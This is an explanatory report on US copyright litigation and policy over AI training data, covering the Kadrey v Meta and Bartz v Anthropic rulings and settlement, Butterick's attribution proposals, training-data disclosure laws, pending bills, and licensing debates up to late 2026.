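The thirteen authors lost anyway because they had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. They had argued instead that Meta's model could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of fees for licensing the books as training data. Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* reports that the judge dismissed both arguments as "clear losers". The snippets were too short to matter, and the argument about fees was circular, because Meta would owe a fee only if its use was not fair.

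In January 2023, Butterick had warned that image generators would "flood the market", so he was early with this idea too. It is less clear that Judge Chhabria got it from him, because the US Copyright Office had set out a similar theory in May 2025 and the judge's main complaint was that the plaintiffs had barely argued it. The plaintiffs' team included the lawyers who had alleged market flooding in 2023, but it failed to prove the claim in the case where it would have mattered most.

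At a hearing in September 2024, Judge Chhabria had told the authors' lawyers that they had not done their job of moving the case forward, and had questioned whether they could adequately represent a class. David Boies's firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, joined the team soon afterwards. When the authors later added another claim over the torrenting, the judge rebuked the firm for a "pattern" of blaming Meta for delays, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*.

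Dilution has its own problems as a legal theory. A human novelist who reads a hundred thrillers can lawfully write a competing one, and Judge Alsup saw no reason to treat a machine's novel differently. The best answer is that the fourth factor concerns the effect of the use, and the use here is copying millions of books to build the machine. The theory would also be awkward in a class action, because AI-written books might hurt a romance writer but not a historian.

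### The price of a pirated book

Class certification increased the damages Anthropic could face. The law sets a range of damages, called statutory damages, for each registered work infringed, as it does for CMI violations. Anthropic had obtained hundreds of thousands of eligible books in the same way, so the lawyers could use common evidence to show infringement for all of them.

Anthropic tried to appeal before trial by citing the Kadrey ruling, so a defendant was again using a case that Saveri and Butterick had started. According to IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Asks Judge Alsup’s Permission to File Interlocutory Appeal* (2025), the company argued that the split between the two judges was a reason to get guidance from the Ninth Circuit first. On 25 August 2025, with the trial set for December, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

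The settlement covers 482,460 titles, a small fraction of the seven million files. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent, and a copyright registered within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The table compares the settlement with what a jury could have awarded for the same titles.

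| Basis | Per work | For 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement, before fees and costs | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), Judge Alsup pointed out that the authors were getting four times the $750 minimum, which is also the most common award. They were also getting only about 2% of the maximum. Both comparisons are fair. The authors had a strong case on the downloading, but they could still have lost at trial or on appeal, and they would have had to prove that Anthropic infringed wilfully to win the higher sums.

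Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. In return, it got a release from claims over its past copying of the listed books, but not from claims about outputs or future conduct. It certified that it had not used the LibGen or PiLiMi books in any commercial model. Because Judge Alsup had already held that the training was fair use, the $1.5 billion mainly settled claims over acquiring and keeping pirated books, though people often describe it as payment for training Claude.

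Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had dismissed the output claims in Tremblay, took over the case and gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then rightsholders had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.5 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes a calculation that this leaves about $3,127 for each claimed work. If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher generally split the money equally.

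*Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the first instalment is about $2,203.56 per work. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that payments began in the last week of November 2026. The rest will follow once Anthropic has made its final deposit. Two groups of lawyers outside class counsel have appealed their exclusion from the fees, and a class member whose objection the judge had overruled also filed a notice of appeal.

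### Suits that followed Bartz

Edward Lee, the law professor who runs the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, uses the term "Shadow Library Strategy" for suing over the piracy and avoiding the argument over training. Wolters Kluwer found that most new book suits against AI companies include a piracy allegation. A settlement sets no precedent, so these plaintiffs are relying on one trial judge's reasoning and on the amount Anthropic agreed to pay.

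Music publishers are the clearest example of Bartz leading to another claim. Concord and other publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics, without alleging piracy. After Judge Alsup described Anthropic's downloads, they tried to add a piracy claim, but Judge Eumi Lee refused to let them. In January 2026 they filed a second suit, accusing the company of using BitTorrent to take songbooks and sheet music. They have said that they learned of the downloads from Bartz, an unusually direct acknowledgement of where a claim came from. Butterick's influence on the claim was indirect, if he had any.

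Judge Alsup's reasoning would also help the Kadrey plaintiffs. In June 2026 they asked Judge Chhabria for permission to appeal early on the downloading, but not on dilution, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). He refused in July because he preferred to send the Ninth Circuit all the questions together after a final judgment in one of the Meta cases. In the order, reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026), he conceded that the issue was difficult and that "Judge Alsup's opinion makes a good point".

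That judgment may come in another plaintiff's case. Entrepreneur Media, a publisher, is suing Meta on its own behalf, and Judge Chhabria has set the trial for 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). If that case settles, another individual suit against Meta will take the trial date. The Kadrey authors still have their distribution claim, but it must survive summary judgment before they can gather evidence for a class.

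In early 2024, Saveri and Butterick's clients in the California suits against OpenAI asked Judge Stein in New York to stop the later class actions that authors had brought there, arguing that the California suits covered the same dispute and came first. He refused. Lieff Cabraser and Susman Godfrey, which later led Bartz, were among the firms that had brought the New York suits. In April 2025 a federal panel sent the California cases to Judge Stein for pretrial proceedings with those suits and the *New York Times* case. Fair use is a central question there too, and neither California ruling on it binds him.

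## Licensing and disclosure of training data

In his post criticising Copilot, Butterick proposed that it keep the source and licence of each piece of code attached to that code as it passed through the model. A programmer could then see where every part of a suggestion came from, or ask for a function drawn only from MIT-licensed code. Butterick compared this to a chain of custody, the record lawyers use to show that evidence is authentic. He thought regulators were very likely to require something similar, probably in the EU before the US.

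Debates about training data often mix up four demands: disclosure, attribution, consent and payment. If a company trains an image generator on an illustrator's drawings, disclosure would tell her that the company used them, and attribution would put her name on the generated pictures that draw on them. Consent would let her refuse, and payment would give her some of the money. A company can meet one demand and ignore the rest, for example by publishing a list of every work it copied without paying for any of them.

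A chain of custody is mainly a form of attribution. It would not have brought programmers any money, and their licences already allowed copying under certain conditions. In the same post, Butterick rejected the idea of a new open-source licence forbidding AI training, because open-source licences have never restricted what people use the code for.

### Tracing an output to its source

Butterick anticipated the main technical objection, that a model does not store its training code in labelled pieces. Each example slightly adjusts parameters that all the others adjust too, so an ordinary suggestion has no single source whose licence could be attached to it. He replied that the limits of current systems might not last.

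At present, a company can search for a match after the model has produced something. GitHub later added a feature to Copilot that compares suggestions with public code on its site and shows the user any matching repositories and their licences. This catches the clearest copying, but most suggestions have no close match. Ortiz (2023), in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, quoted GitHub's estimate that about 1% of suggestions might contain a snippet longer than roughly 150 characters that matched the training code.

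A match can also lead to the wrong person. A search for the *Eloquent JavaScript* exercise that Codex reproduced would probably have found the students who had posted their answers on GitHub, not the textbook's author.

### How the predictions turned out

In an update to the post from about April 2023, Butterick noted that the EU was proposing mandatory transparency about datasets, and called this consistent with his prediction that the EU would outpace the US. He was right that the EU would move first, but he had predicted rules that would show the connection between inputs and outputs, which a list of datasets does not do.

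Butterick predicted that careful organisations would ban AI coding tools, but conceded in about February 2026 that he had been wrong. He had expected even less careful organisations to give up Copilot after finding a "giant license violation" in their code. One likely reason the bans never came is that Microsoft took on some of the risk. Butterick had written in 2022 that nobody could expect Microsoft to offer users a blanket indemnity, but in 2023 the company promised to defend paying customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output if they kept the tool's filters on.

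Butterick still thinks the underlying question is open. In the same update, he quoted the programming-language engineer Chris Lattner, who said that an AI system had written a compiler by effectively translating large parts of two existing compilers in its training data. This illustrates the problem Butterick described in 2022, but it also suggests that programmers can recognise the problem and keep using the tools.

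### What the disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks them to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Act also partly addresses consent by requiring companies to have a policy for respecting copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining.

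California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including where they came from, whether they contain copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

Disclosure rules like these could have helped the authors who sued OpenAI in 2023, who had to estimate the size of Books2 and guess its source. They would not help a programmer trying to trace ten lines of code from Copilot to their author and licence. A summary might list public GitHub repositories as training data, which would leave the programmer millions of files to search. Even a complete list of files would not show which ones had shaped those ten lines.

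American law does not otherwise require attribution in this situation, since the Ninth Circuit held in *Doe v. GitHub* that section 1202(b) does not cover new code that never carried a notice. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on training data, but none has become law:

- The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act (2024) would have made companies send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works they had used before releasing a model.
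- The TRAIN Act (2024, reintroduced in 2025) would let copyright owners subpoena a company's training records if they believed in good faith that it had used their work.
- The COPIED Act (2024, reintroduced in 2025) would forbid removing information about a work's origin, and would forbid training on works that carry it without the owner's consent.
- The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (2025) would let people sue companies that trained on their copyrighted works or personal data without consent.

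The first bill lapsed when its Congress ended, and the others will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. The TRAIN Act would probably help plaintiffs like Butterick's the most. The authors suing Meta learned the extent of its downloading only through discovery, so they had to sue first. The COPIED Act comes closest to a chain of custody, but it protects the labels on works used to train a model and would not add labels to the model's output.

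### Links to Congress and the Copyright Office

Karla Ortiz, one of the Andersen plaintiffs, is the most direct link between Butterick's cases and Congress. She testified before a Senate subcommittee on 12 July 2023. In her written testimony, she said a federal judge had "sustained important parts" of the complaint in Doe v. GitHub, which was true, though he had also dismissed many of the claims. She then cited her own suit, warned that lawsuits might not be enough, and asked for consent, credit, compensation and full transparency.

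Ortiz (2023), in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz*, called dataset transparency a "vital policy", compared it to the labels on food and medicine, and pointed to the EU's proposal, as Butterick had done that spring. She also argued that nobody could treat a system's outputs as separate from its inputs, which is close to the collage theory in her lawsuit. She asked that registering a copyright at any point before trial be enough to sue. That October, Judge Orrick dismissed her infringement claim because she had not registered her work.

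Ortiz's testimony put two of Butterick's cases and a good deal of his reasoning into the Senate's record. It is much harder to show that her testimony affected legislation. No sponsor of the four bills is known to have credited her or the lawsuits, and other people were lobbying too. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023) lists the general counsel of Universal Music Group as a witness at the same hearing.

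Ortiz also spoke at one of the Copyright Office's listening sessions. When the Office asked for written comments on AI in August 2023, it received more than 10,000. Neither Butterick nor Saveri is known to have sent one.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) discusses two of Butterick's cases, *Kadrey* and *Andersen*. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria dismissed the claim that the model itself was an infringing copy, while Judge Orrick let a similar claim proceed in *Andersen*. The Office thought the difference was justified because only the artists in *Andersen* had adequately alleged that their works remained inside the model. It concluded that copying a model infringes only if the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work in question. The cases helped the Office work out its position, which is narrower than the one Butterick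 had argued.

The Office opposed a compulsory licence, under which companies could use any work at a rate set by law, because fixed rates are hard to undo and might stop a market from developing. It also thought that making owners opt out was inconsistent with the principle of consent. It recommended leaving the licensing market alone for now. If licensing failed for some types of work, it suggested extended collective licensing, in which an organisation negotiates for everyone in a field except those who opt out.

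The report's status is still uncertain. The Copyright Office released it as a pre-publication version the day before the Trump administration reportedly fired Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use Amid Major Leadership Shakeup*, 2025). She contested her removal and was still testifying as Register a year later (Perlmutter, *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) notes that a final version would not bind the courts but could persuade them.

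### Who gets licensing deals

AI companies have been buying licences. OpenAI has signed deals with the Associated Press, News Corp, the Financial Times and Condé Nast, among others. The Copyright Office cites press reports that Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, earned $104 million from AI licensing in a single year and that the academic publisher Wiley expected to earn $44 million. EFF put the whole market for training data at $2.5 billion.

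EFF believes developers are making licensing deals partly to avoid lawsuits. If so, Butterick deserves some credit for the deals, as does everyone else who sued. But Shutterstock licensed images to OpenAI in 2021, before any of these cases, and some deals give companies material they could not easily scrape.

Licensing money goes mostly to businesses with large catalogues, because a company can license millions of photographs in one negotiation. Finding and paying most individual programmers or illustrators would cost more than their work is worth as training data. Even when a catalogue owner agrees, the people who made the works may not have a say. Ortiz told the Senate that Adobe had trained its image generator on pictures from its stock library without letting contributors opt in or out.

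### Licensing through class actions

In a class action, lawyers could in principle negotiate for the people these deals leave out. Nguyen and Porter, two law professors at the University of Washington, argue that settlements may offer the best chance of a licensing system, since neither Congress nor regulators can keep up with the technology. One of their examples is Andersen, in which Stability AI and the other defendants allegedly copied every artist's work in the same way, so a court could decide the claim about training inputs for all of them at once. Claims about outputs would be harder to certify because they depend on individual works. A judge would also have to approve any settlement, which gives lesser-known artists some protection they would not have in a private deal.

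Nguyen and Porter call their proposal "fair licensing" and set three conditions for it:

- creators must be able to opt out
- companies must not be able to widen the scope of the licence on their own
- human authors must receive attribution

Under the fuller version of these conditions, artists could join or leave at any time and would keep control over how future technologies use their work. The attribution condition has the same problem as Butterick's chain of custody. A company could publish a list of everyone whose work it had licensed, but it could not reliably say whose work contributed to a particular picture.

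The Google Books litigation is also a precedent against this use of class actions. Authors and publishers tried to settle it by letting Google sell access to whole books. In 2011 a federal judge rejected the settlement, largely because it would have licensed future uses of books whose owners had never agreed. He suggested that an opt-in system would meet many of the objections. That would be fairer, but it would lose much of the advantage of including people who never reply, as a class action does. The Bartz settlement avoided the problem by covering only Anthropic's past conduct, so it paid authors without creating a licence.

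Fair use is a further obstacle, because a company has little reason to pay a class of artists if it can lawfully train on their work without permission. Nguyen and Porter think the companies should lose on fair use, but the judges in Bartz and Kadrey both found that the training in their cases was fair use.

### The objections of Kuhn and EFF

Bradley Kuhn, who directs the Software Freedom Conservancy, told Bloomberg Law that the Conservancy's talks about joining the Copilot suit had collapsed because the lawyers cared more about getting money for programmers than about changing the system. For Kuhn, the purpose of an open-source licence is to keep software freely available, which paying the original author does not achieve. The GPL, for example, requires people who distribute modified versions of a program to share their source code. His objection is strong against the Copilot suit but weaker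 against the later cases, because novelists and illustrators usually want to sell their work.

EFF objects to the whole strategy. In a review of 2025, it argued that expanding copyright "won't protect jobs from automation" and that broad licensing requirements would favour the largest technology companies, which can afford to pay. EFF is right about jobs, since a generator trained only on licensed pictures can replace an illustrator just as well as one trained on unlicensed pictures. Licensing fees might compensate the illustrator for the use of her old work, but they would not replace lost commissions. Whether licensing would favour large companies depends more on its terms. The Copyright Office suggested that small developers could pay a percentage of their revenue instead of a large sum upfront, and it expected much academic research to be fair use anyway.

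Butterick did not respond to Kuhn's specific charge. He told Bloomberg Law that he and his clients were not against AI and wanted a stable relationship between creators, AI companies and customers. He argued that if artists cannot make a living, the companies will eventually run short of new work to train on. On whether copyright is the right tool, he said that he did not have to wait for a new law and would apply existing legal tools. That is a reasonable answer from a lawyer with clients to represent, but a court applying existing law can award damages or order a company to stop, and is poorly placed to design the relationship he describes.

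### The Justice Department's filing

In October 2025, the Chamber of Progress, a group funded by technology companies, asked President Trump to have the Justice Department oppose large plaintiff classes in AI copyright cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). Judge Alsup had certified the Bartz class three months earlier.

On 1 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice filed a statement of interest in the OpenAI litigation before Judge Stein, which includes the suits Butterick filed for Tremblay and Silverman. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) describes the filing as apparently the government's first in the copyright cases over AI training. The department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training a language model on copyrighted text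 is fair use, and that courts should judge any infringing output separately. It rejects the market dilution theory and calls the Copyright Office's reasoning on it "threadbare".

The Department makes much the same argument about licensing as EFF. It says that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees, and that the fees would mostly benefit established news organisations. It also says that licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, but it takes no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible.

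The filing also mentions a White House proposal from March 2026, which encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing without deciding when a company needs a licence. This proposal is hard to combine with the Department's position on fair use, because if the Department is right, companies would have little reason to join a collective system for training data.

Matthew Sag, a law professor who supports the companies on fair use, thinks the Department goes slightly too far in separating training from output. He argues that if a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels reliably produced close imitations of them, its output would obviously be relevant to whether the training was fair. He agrees with the Department's conclusion, however, and points out that Judge Stein is free to ignore the filing. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he also told the court that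 licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. The Copyright Office's evidence supports him on blog posts and online comments, but not on books, news or stock photographs, for which companies are already buying licences.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in early November that Judge Stein had not yet ruled and that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for his decision. A win for OpenAI would not end licensing altogether. The Department itself notes that publishers could still sell access to paywalled articles and live news. Programmers with public code on GitHub have no such access to sell, so a win for OpenAI would leave Butterick's first clients very little to bargain with.
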